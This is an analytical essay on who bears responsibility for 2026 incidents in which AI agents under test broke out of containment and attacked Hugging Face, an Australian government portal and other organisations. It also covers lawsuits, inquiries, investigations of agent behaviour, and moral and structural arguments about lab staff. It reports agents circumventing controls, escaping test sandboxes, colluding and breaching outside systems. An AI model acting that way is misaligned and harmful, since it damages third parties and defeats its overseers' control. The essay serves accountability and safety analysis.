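Other labs have had similar accidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). "Misconfigured" means that people made a mistake in setting up the tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar breach of the country's government websites.

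Responsibility is harder to assign if a lab hires another company to test its model. Suppose the testing company mistakenly leaves an internet connection open, and the model uses it to enter a stranger's computer. The lab can truthfully say that it did not build the test environment, and the testing company that it did not train the model. The lab knew more about what the model might do, but the testing company knew more about what the environment allowed.

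This is the problem of many hands spread across two companies, but it leaves no responsibility gap, because each company knew it lacked half the relevant information and could have asked the other for it. The lab could have insisted on inspecting the environment, and the tester could have asked how earlier versions of the model had behaved. An investigator should therefore find out who agreed to check the connection, who could stop the test, and who had to watch it. If the contract assigned none of these jobs, the people who negotiated it bear some responsibility.

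Scattered records can make such an investigation difficult. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that agents spread a decision over many steps, leave the evidence in several places and make it unclear who was responsible for what. When agents delegate work from one company to another, the evidence connecting a person to a decision may disappear. His argument is theoretical, and he has not measured how often this happens. But he usefully distinguishes evidence that a company followed its process from evidence that lets an outsider judge whether the process was adequate to the risk. A lab and its tester might both have complete checklists and still be unable to show why anyone thought the environment was secure.

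### Inquiries, police and courts

American officials first directed their criticism and questions at OpenAI. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general said the company had allowed the attack on Hugging Face to happen. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that it let its tool attack another company. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions in September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them, Republican Josh Hawley, gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley considered it reckless for OpenAI to continue testing after it had detected the behaviour.

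HeadTopics stated that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for a hack the Australian prime minister called minor. The police did not investigate, because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation is weak evidence that nobody broke the law.

The government commissioned a rapid review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. They include considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time and options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a report on a small website that tracks such incidents. The government did not release the findings, so Australians have not seen its account of who made which mistake. Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered,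 helped conduct the review.

An offence of failing to prevent harm would address the responsibility gap, because a prosecutor could ask whether the company had taken adequate precautions instead of trying to prove that someone intended the breach. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was "loaded". The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027. For now, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that they decide whether to report such a breach.

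California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is the most serious legal challenge so far. The state contends that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. No court had ruled on these allegations by 17 November.

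California is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add parties later. It has not yet named a person as a defendant. Florida, by contrast, sued both OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to consumers (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

California is asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, the return of money and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI admitted 80 losses of control to the state. If the court counted each one as a single violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. That is less than OpenAI was spending each day in the autumn to search its records for past incidents, which was more than $500,000. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger total, but an order to change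 how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties.

The suit also shows that a state with the power to demand documents may still not get them. California subpoenaed OpenAI in October and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent, because it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. Both could be right about what OpenAI disclosed, since a company can publish a lot without providing the records that would show who knew what. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, citing NBC News, reported that OpenAI had made 27 of the more than 80 incidents public.

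OpenAI also objects that California has singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That supports the structural reading, since the same problem seems to occur under different managers. But it also weakens the excuse of ignorance, because if every major lab knows that agents can escape from tests, a lab that runs such a test can foresee the risk.

### The agents' attack or OpenAI's attack?

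In *Natural pacing through human accountability*, the software entrepreneur Mathias Biilmann (2026) thinks that common descriptions of these accidents hide who is responsible. People readily credit humans for working on safety, he observes, but seldom mention a human role when things go wrong. Independent reports on the incidents refer to "agents' behavior" or describe AIs as having "colluded", and he asks why nobody chose a title like "Investigation of OpenAI's cyberattack on Hugging Face". He argues that large teams train models deliberately and at great expense, and that some of those people failed to build strong enough controls. If employees of his own company, Netlify, accidentally attacked a competitor, he would expect serious legal consequences and would find it hard to blame the company's cloud servers.

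OpenAI's August statement fits his complaint. In it, OpenAI says its models "circumvented controls" and "took actions" but does not mention the employees who reduced the safeguards. In the 1990s, Nissenbaum described a similar habit of blaming the computer.

Biilmann objects to the title of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), among others. METR is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the models had done. That question was about the agents, and they could answer it only by describing the agents' behaviour.

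Investigators need such descriptions to prevent another accident. Similarly, an air accident investigator has to describe the stall before asking who trained the pilot or approved the design. An agent that misunderstood the limits of its task needs a different remedy from one that recognised the limits and disregarded them. If training had rewarded agents for ignoring limits, a stronger barrier around the test would leave the cause in place. Investigators don't have to make this distinction when a server fails in the ordinary way, so Biilmann's comparison with cloud computing is only partly apt.

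METR's proposals for future investigations suggest that investigators can explain the agents' behaviour and also trace the human decisions behind it, although METR did not write its report as an answer to Biilmann. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. Training data and interviews lead back to decisions that people made, so an account of the agents' behaviour becomes an evasion only if the investigation stops there.

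The language also doesn't determine who pays. Australia's government called the intruder "a rogue AI agent" and still proposed penalties for AI companies. California rejects talk of rogue AI as science fiction, but its complaint refers both to agents that "launched a cyberattack" and to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". A clear description can say both that OpenAI tested its agents without adequate containment and that the agents broke into Hugging Face.

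Biilmann also insists on human responsibility because he believes that companies that answer for what their software does will slow down of their own accord, since no business can survive constant accidents. He cites the robotaxi company Cruise, which collapsed after it launched driverless rides too early and had an accident with a pedestrian, while its more careful competitor Waymo expanded. This works only if other people find out about the accidents. A collision in the street has witnesses, but Kwon admits that the breach in Australia might have gone unnoticed. Small accidents must also come before any very large one, which Biilmann considers likely but cannot guarantee.

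### Whether there was a gap

The incidents involve several decisions, and the case for a gap differs between them.

| What happened | Could people at OpenAI have foreseen it? | Could they have controlled it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' individual actions against Hugging Face | Probably not in detail | Only by watching the test and stopping it |
| Testing with reduced safeguards and weak containment | The risk, yes: OpenAI was testing the ability to attack computers, and warning signs had appeared since May | Yes, by improving the containment or postponing the test |
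| The Medicare breach in June | Less clearly: the behaviour had emerged weeks earlier, but the Hugging Face attack had not yet happened | Yes, by restricting or monitoring the agent's access |
| The delay in telling Australia | Yes | Yes |
| Further breaches after July | Yes | Yes, if necessary by suspending the tests |

The first row comes closest to what Matthias described. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack that particular company, but a dog's owner doesn't know whom the dog will bite either. A lab can have a good reason to reduce safeguards in a test, since it may need to know what a model could do without them. But reducing them makes it more important to isolate the model.

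The Medicare breach deserves a more cautious judgement. It happened before the Hugging Face attack, though it looks like a repeat because OpenAI discovered it later. The attack therefore cannot show that the June breach was foreseeable. That depends on what people at OpenAI knew by 18 June. After July, however, nobody at the company could reasonably call such a breach unimaginable, and employees at other labs had read the same news.

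A company may be able to foresee a harm that a particular employee knew nothing about. The person who noticed the behaviour in May may have had no authority over the July test, and whoever approved the test may never have heard about the behaviour. The public evidence does not show who knew about the behaviour or who had authority over the test. The organisation had warnings and could have acted on them, but it failed to connect the two. This is a problem of many hands, which an investigator with access to the records could try to resolve.

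Agents also change when a person can intervene. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains that institutions usually assign responsibility at identifiable decision points, but an agent can combine several of these points before anyone sees the result. A supervisor who is formally in charge may then have no real chance to prevent the harm. The decisions that matter come earlier, when someone starts the test, chooses what the agent can access and decides whether anyone will monitor it.

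Investigating incidents afterwards is a poor substitute for catching them as they happen. OpenAI's search for past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 specialised processors, which few governments or victims could match. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. If a test continues after an alarm, whoever received the alarm won't be able to claim they didn't know.

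## The argument that it is a moral failure of individuals

An investigator with full access to OpenAI's records might find out who noticed the agents' behaviour in May and who approved the July test. She would still have to decide whether those people deserve blame. Critics who blame people at the labs rely on four premises, and they have to establish them separately for each person:

1. The person knows, or ought to know, that the lab's work endangers others.
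2. The person could act differently at a bearable cost.
3. What the person does either affects the danger or makes them complicit in it.
4. The person has no excuse and no justification.

Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies deserving blame, for example because they acted under threat. Someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances. The argument that individuals have failed morally may hold for a chief executive but not for an engineer. It may also show that a researcher was wrong to keep quiet without showing that she was wrong to keep her job.

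### Coxon, Soares and a charge against alignment researchers

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he did not call it fake.

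A race is a structural explanation, but Coxon also appealed to individuals, asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

Two Anthropic employees publicly supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

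Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, directs his criticism at the leaders. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he admits he is not sure whether someone is justified in building a technology that threatens everyone's life because they can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

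Soares also accuses Anthropic's leaders of evasion. In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once. The closest Amodei came to answering was saying that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

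A third critic, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, blames alignment researchers. Their history, *What just happened?*, describes how people who joined the labs to make AI safe helped to make it more powerful. The critic argues that individuals persuaded themselves that whatever they wanted to work on would reduce the danger, and that the community around them was too afraid of powerful people to point out this self-deception.

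One of the essay's examples is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. A senior OpenAI researcher presented it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several safety-minded colleagues joined the project. ChatGPT later reused much of WebGPT's code. The essay's author also faults themselves for once voting down a post that criticised the alignment community's silence about AI companies. They feared alienating OpenAI, and now feel horrified by how "sycophantic" that was.

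The former employee wants to "hold accountable" those involved, but thinks no existing institution is reliable enough to serve as a tribunal. The former employee instead wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and to base their decisions about whom to work for, fund and associate with on people's willingness to have those conversations. This resembles accountability as Bovens defines it, even though the forum is informal, because its members can ask questions and a researcher who loses funding or colleagues has faced consequences.

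### What people at the labs know

People can be blamed for risking a catastrophe without knowing that it will happen, just as a man who lets his dog off its lead can be blamed without knowing that it will hurt someone. Someone who puts the danger from AI above 10%, as Hubinger does, can't claim to be unaware of it. According to Marks, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported a stronger claim from Coxon, that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. Outsiders can't check what he heard, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because leaders of several labs have acknowledged the risk publicly.

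Employees further down the hierarchy have patchier knowledge of the dangers. An OpenAI engineer may never have thought hard about extinction, and selective hiring may have surrounded her with colleagues who dismiss the risk. She would still have heard of more ordinary dangers. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in the autumn because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough. The AI blogger Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes Robinson's worries as mundane and says extinction is not Robinson's main concern. The engineer would also have read about the summer's break-ins.

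People can also look at the same evidence and honestly disagree. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) accepts that powerful AI carries serious risks but warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about the subject. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, half of Hubinger's minimum, and reasonable people may well put it lower still.

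A lower estimate of the risk weakens the knowledge premise less than one might expect. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people still means 80 million expected deaths, and an engineer who believed a bridge had a 1% chance of collapsing under traffic would be wrong to open it. Disagreement about the risk matters more to the fourth premise, because a smaller risk is easier to justify by AI's possible benefits to medicine or science.

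The moral critic can also question how someone arrived at a low estimate, since a person who avoids inconvenient evidence may be sincere and still be at fault. *What just happened?* gives the example of "overhang" arguments. According to these arguments, restraining one ingredient of AI progress, such as better algorithms, lets the others accumulate, and progress jumps abruptly when the restraint ends, so advancing now seems safer. But safety-minded people used this reasoning to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit the overall pace.

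Sam Altman made such an argument in 2022 or 2023, claiming that faster algorithmic progress would help prevent a surplus of computing power. The former employee later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the surplus, and concluded that he had been lying about his motives. But Altman may have changed his mind or thought that other benefits mattered more. Sincerity is difficult to judge from outside, and the essay concedes that it is hard to know why any particular person accepted a particular argument.

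As a practical remedy, it proposes that people who make complicated decisions publish the beliefs those decisions depend on, and say so openly when a belief proves false or they come to rely on a different one. If Amodei had publicly said he intended to keep Anthropic from pushing forward the most advanced AI, employees and outsiders could have challenged him when the company began to do so. Publishing these beliefs would make a convenient change of mind easier to notice, though it would not reveal anyone's motives.

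### What it costs to act differently

Coxon resigned two months before his shares in Anthropic would have started to become his, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that he later pledged to donate his equity, so he may still have held some, perhaps from OpenAI. His example shows that at least one person could bear the loss, but not that everyone could, since a 27-year-old with marketable skills is in a better position than someone who needs an employer to stay in the country.

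In November Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees became millionaires, according to The Week (2026). This weakens the argument that leaving would cause employees financial hardship. Before the sale, an employee who left might have given up a fortune, though missing a chance to become rich is different from being unable to pay the rent. An employee who can now sell her shares gives up much less by leaving.

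Employees can also object without resigning. Hubinger and Marks spoke out while working at Anthropic, and in July more than 1,300 employees of several labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. Speaking in a crowd is safer than speaking alone, though, and senior staff are harder to punish. Zvi reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the week Robinson resigned. He said the company felt forced to do it, so the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent.

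A commenter on *What just happened?* wrote that their research group had thought of several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023, but decided not to publish them and worked on theory instead. The group got almost no credit for its restraint and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The commenter also pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the essay praises for his integrity, became well known because he had joined OpenAI and then left, and argued that someone with the foresight never to join would have had trouble getting noticed.

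Another commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times his income by making AI more powerful, but that he would much rather not die. The first commenter doubted that most people could resist money and status for long. He argued that their beliefs shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and that they seldom decide to help kill everyone for a fortune. If he is right, acting differently also takes a constant effort to keep one's judgement sound. That effort may be bearable, but the need for it makes failure easier to understand.

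Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic until February 2026, similarly wrote in a farewell post that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*).

Leaders have more room to act. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company paused the training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has an interest in presenting the pause as a sacrifice, and outsiders cannot measure what it lost. But its leaders can't now say that pausing is impossible. How long they could pause while competitors continued is a harder question, and the structural argument relies on it.

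### "Someone else would do it"

An employee may accept all this but say that her refusal would change nothing because the company would replace her. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit counted ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral reasoning. He imagined engineers who ignore a one-in-a-million chance that, on any given day, a part of a nuclear reactor will fail and cause a catastrophe. If many reactors have many such parts, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. When an outcome is terrible enough, even a tiny chance of affecting it deserves weight.

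Suppose an engineer has one chance in 1,000 of being decisive, and that if she is decisive, her refusal cuts the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. With eight billion lives at stake, her refusal saves

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 lives in expectation.

Replacement reduces this number, but not to zero. If a new recruit would undo the effect in nine out of ten cases where she would have been decisive, 8,000 expected lives remain. If no one replaced her but her original chance of being decisive were only one in a million, the figure would be 80, which is still a lot to weigh against one person's career.

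The numbers are invented, and different ones can support staying. Suppose the engineer is unusually careful, and there is also one chance in 500 that her departure raises the risk by one percentage point because nobody else catches a flaw. Leaving would then cause 160,000 expected deaths and prevent 80,000, so she should stay. Parfit's answer rebuts the claim that her choice is too small to matter, but it doesn't establish which choice is better. A safety researcher can use the same multiplication to defend taking a job at a lab.

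Anthropic makes a version of the replacement argument about itself. When the company dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* reported. In its new policy, the company warned that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But a company is much harder to replace than an engineer, so its choice is more likely to be decisive.

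There is some evidence that individuals have made a difference, though not always the one they intended. According to *What just happened?*, DeepMind paid little attention to large language models until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and consolidated the effort to build them. Irving was one of several alignment researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people preferred in comparisons. Paul Christiano, another of those researchers, has since argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained the model on examples of good dialogue.

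The essay disputes this with a result from OpenAI. Raters preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to answers from a model that had learned from examples and had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The AI evaluator Beth Barnes has objected that the comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the smaller model had learned to please those particular raters. The result makes it likely that the researchers' work mattered, but nobody can say how much later ChatGPT would have succeeded without them.

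Coxon may have had the opposite effect. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Zvi credits him with the tipping point in a "preference cascade", in which people express a view they had kept to themselves once they see others doing it. This is one commentator's judgement, and the events had several causes, including the attack on Hugging Face. Still, if one resignation can prompt others, refusal can achieve more than the loss of one employee's work.

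People who say that someone else would do the work also tend to overlook that, when ChatGPT launched, the people most likely to do it were alignment researchers at other labs, who were using the same excuse. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference on its own. On that view, if two groups each build a dangerous system because the other would, neither is excused.

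### Complicity without making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that a group commits is accountable for what the group does, regardless of whether their own contribution makes a difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the absence of any one crew would have barely changed the destruction, yet it seems wrong to conclude that no airman bore any responsibility for it.

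An engineer who trains a model as her part of a planned release meets this condition even if ten others could do her job. Kutz therefore gives the moral critic a way to establish the third premise without estimating anyone's chance of being decisive. But a person can be complicit only if the group is doing something wrong, so the engineers are not complicit if the company is justified in building the model. The principle also gives little guidance on how much blame each participant deserves. The engineer who designs the training run presumably deserves more than a recruiter who fills a vacancy on her team.

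Safety staff are a difficult case. A researcher may join a lab only to make its models less dangerous, but the company may cite her tests when it decides to release one. If she supplies the tests even though she thinks the release is reckless, she is taking part in that decision. It is harder to say that of her if she states openly that the tests are insufficient, though she still works for the company.

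### The claim to be safer than the competition

The most common justification is that someone less careful would otherwise lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23, a critic of Anthropic, writes that its models misbehave less than OpenAI's, that its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and that it has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices. If these claims are right, the benefits are real, and an employee could reasonably take them into account.

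However, the justification works only if the company can use its lead. CA23 interprets Anthropic's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. On current evidence, the critic expects that lead to be shorter than a month. Even a month would be a small gain in exchange for helping to accelerate the race.

*What just happened?* compares this kind of reasoning to an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. Other investors are trying to do the same, and each one's decision depends on the others'. The essay adds that Amodei, by leading the work on ever larger models at OpenAI, helped create the competition that Anthropic now claims to protect people from. Someone who helped start an emergency may still be the right person to deal with it, but he has less right to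 treat it as something others forced on him.

Soares's reply is powerful because he grants the justification for the sake of argument. A lab that builds dangerous AI only because its rivals would do worse still has a duty to try to end the race. Suppose a ship's officer takes command in a storm because the other officers are drunk. Being the most competent person on board may entitle her to steer, but she must also radio for help and make for harbour. Her competence would not excuse sailing deeper into the storm and selling tickets.

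Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin over whether Anthropic does enough. Calvin first pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that helps to build AI, the loss of the promise to pause, and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. Amodei pointed to the company's support for a California safety law and for export controls, its delay of a powerful model, its clash with the Pentagon, and its contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Zvi accepts that Amodei's choices involved substantial sacrifices, but concludes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

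Both lists can be accurate. They show a company that sometimes tries to change the circumstances and sometimes makes them worse. Hardly anybody could meet Soares's demand for "everything in your power" if it were taken literally. A more modest version would ask leaders to describe the danger plainly, support limits that would also bind their own company, and avoid weakening those limits when they become inconvenient. Amodei's answer to Cooper, as Soares describes it, does not describe the danger plainly enough, and Calvin's complaint about the draft bill concerns the weakening of limits.

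### A failing that most people would share

Some people who accept the criticism think blame is too harsh a response. In an online exchange about whether AI researchers should speak more bravely, one participant argued that someone who fails to engage seriously with the case against their own work has a stain on their character. He thought, however, that most people would fail in the same way by default, so the failure isn't a sign of unusual wickedness. Another participant objected that most people do not commit this failure, because they do not work at AI labs or spend their lives on anything with comparable power over others. In this participant's view, people who are clever enough to find ways to gain such power, and who choose to seek it, take on a duty to use it well.

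The two claims are compatible, since it can be true both that most people would fail if they worked at a lab and that most people never put themselves in that position. The more common a failing is, the less it reveals about a person's character. If nearly every student had stayed in the room when Darley and Latané's speaker had his seizure, an observer would have learned little about any one of them. But the speaker would have needed help just as much, and the students would still have had reason to regret staying.

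The second participant adds that the standard depends on the role. Most people would also make poor surgeons, which is a reason for them not to operate. This applies fully to someone who founded a lab or sought a job at one in order to influence the future of AI, and less to someone who answered a recruiter's email and wanted an interesting job. *What just happened?* takes a similar position on alignment researchers. The former employee does not consider them unusually unethical and knows of no community of that size that could avoid being corrupted by so much power, but says that plenty of communities are wise enough not to accumulate it.

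### Leaders, safety staff and other employees

The premises hold to different degrees for three groups.

| Group | Knows of the danger | Could act differently | Affects the danger or is complicit | Best remaining defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Yes, by their own public statements | Yes, by speaking plainly, supporting limits or pausing briefly; a long pause alone is in dispute | Both | The lab is safer than its rivals |
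| Safety staff | Yes | Usually, by speaking out or withholding approval; harder for junior staff | Both, but the effect may be to lower the danger | Their work does more good than their departure would |
| Other employees | Often only in part | Depends on savings, visa and seniority | Complicit if they help to build the models; each one's effect is usually small | They did not know, or reasonably trusted people who did |

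The case is strongest against leaders. They have the most knowledge and power, and Turner's campaign at Google suggests that they can ignore well-prepared alternatives from their own staff. It is still hard to show that Amodei was wrong to run an AI company at all, since even Soares is unsure about that. The argument better supports the claim that a leader who believes the danger is grave should say so when a journalist asks.

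Safety staff attract blame partly because they are honest. After Hubinger published his estimate, the writer Cal Newport condemned the company in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Newport would not have noticed an employee who had the same fears and kept quiet. Critics who want researchers to speak up should therefore treat candour as fulfilling part of their duty, while still asking why they stay. Hubinger could answer that someone has to work on the problem he says nobody has solved.

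When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help shape the character of its model Claude, he published his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), along with his views of the company and of safety-focused people who work at AI labs. He had spent years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy studying whether powerful AI would arrive soon and turn out badly, so he cannot plead ignorance and has to argue that his choice was justified. Publishing his views also lets others hold him to them. *What just happened?* asks for similar openness about past work. It gives Christiano some credit for publishing his reasons for working on human feedback, though it finds them defensive, and it complains that almost none of the field's other most influential figures have published such a retrospective.

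Under this argument, most other employees can be blamed for less. An engineer who has never looked into the risk may owe it to others to do so, given what her own managers say in public, and reading the arguments would take her only a few evenings. She may be mistaken without being blameworthy if she then concludes in good faith that the danger is slight. But if she concludes that it is grave, she can no longer plead ignorance and has to decide what she can do about it, given her circumstances.

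## The argument that it is a failure of structure

According to the structural claim, if every leader and engineer whom the moral critics blame resigned tomorrow and equally qualified people replaced them, the labs would still produce similar models with similar safeguards and have about as many accidents. The claim can be true even if the present staff behaved badly, because it concerns what their successors would do. It can also be more or less true, since new managers might spend an extra week on a test without changing much else.

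The claim that replacements would behave like their predecessors is about people who could plausibly get the job and keep it. Someone picked at random might refuse to build the model at all, but no board would appoint her. Defenders of the claim disagree about why the newcomers would act the same way. Some blame competition between labs, others the way each lab is run, and others the economic system.

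### Two labs in a race

Julie Guirado, who directs the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, argues in Persuasion (2026) that AI developers are responding rationally to "a broken incentive structure" and are not malevolent. In her account, each developer believes that someone else will build whatever it doesn't.

A simple model shows how such incentives could lead to a race. Two labs compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same pace, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Slow development is safe. If one lab races, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy both labs, and if both race, the chance is 20%. Each lab's payoff is its share of the market multiplied by the chance of no catastrophe.

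| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 18, B gets 72 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 72, B gets 18 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets 72 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 40 by racing and 18 by slowing down. Lab A therefore races whatever it expects Lab B to do, and Lab B reasons the same way. Both end up with 40, although both would have got 50 by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A new chief executive at Lab A would make no difference if she pursued the same payoffs.

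But she might not if she also counts the deaths a catastrophe would cause. In the table, a catastrophe means only the loss of a company. Let *L* be the loss she assigns to those deaths. Whatever Lab B does, racing gains her 22 and adds ten percentage points to the risk, which raises her expected loss from deaths by *L*/10. She should slow down if *L* is more than 220, a little over twice the value of the whole market. Anyone who takes a threat to eight billion people seriously would set *L* far higher. On these numbers, the outcome depends on the character of the person in charge, and the structural claim fails.

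Leaders who say they fear a catastrophe keep going, usually because they expect a less careful rival to take the lead. That belief changes the game's payoffs. Suppose Lab A thinks the risk is 20% if Lab B races alone but 15% if Lab A races too, because its safer methods would spread. However large *L* is, Lab A will now race if Lab B races. It will slow down if Lab B does, and if Lab B thinks the same way, the two can stop together as soon as each can verify that the other has. In the original game, verification would not be enough because each lab would still gain by cheating, so preventing a race would also require a penalty of more than 22 for racing.

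Real labs choose repeatedly and can watch one another, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. *The silent bomb*, an essay in the socialist journal Links, reads Dario Amodei's September call to slow the race as an admission that the companies cannot stop on their own, because whoever slows down loses. Yet OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and Anthropic put off starting its next model, without waiting for a binding agreement. These delays lasted weeks, which suggests that competition limits how long a lab can stop but leaves its leaders some choice within that limit.

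### Robinson's essay on OpenAI's culture

A lab without competitors could still run its tests badly. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, international nuclear experts began to speak of "safety culture", the shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger. Their first report mainly blamed operators who had broken the rules. In 1992, knowing more about the reactor, they shifted the emphasis to its design, including its control rods. These could briefly raise the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down, a flaw that existed however well the operators behaved.

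David Robinson, who led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, makes a similar argument about OpenAI. In October 2026 he explained his resignation in The Atlantic, under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*), but that the company rushes from one launch to the next without taking enough care.

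Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In an NPR interview (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, WBOI, 2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but was inadequate for agents that act in the world. He argued in the essay that the method "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

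Robinson wants labs to have layers of safeguards, as busy airports and nuclear power stations do. If an aircraft mechanic has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, other safeguards should prevent a disaster. OpenAI could learn how to build such layers from people who have done it, but as far as Robinson knows, he never met a colleague with experience in aviation or nuclear safety in his three and a half years there.

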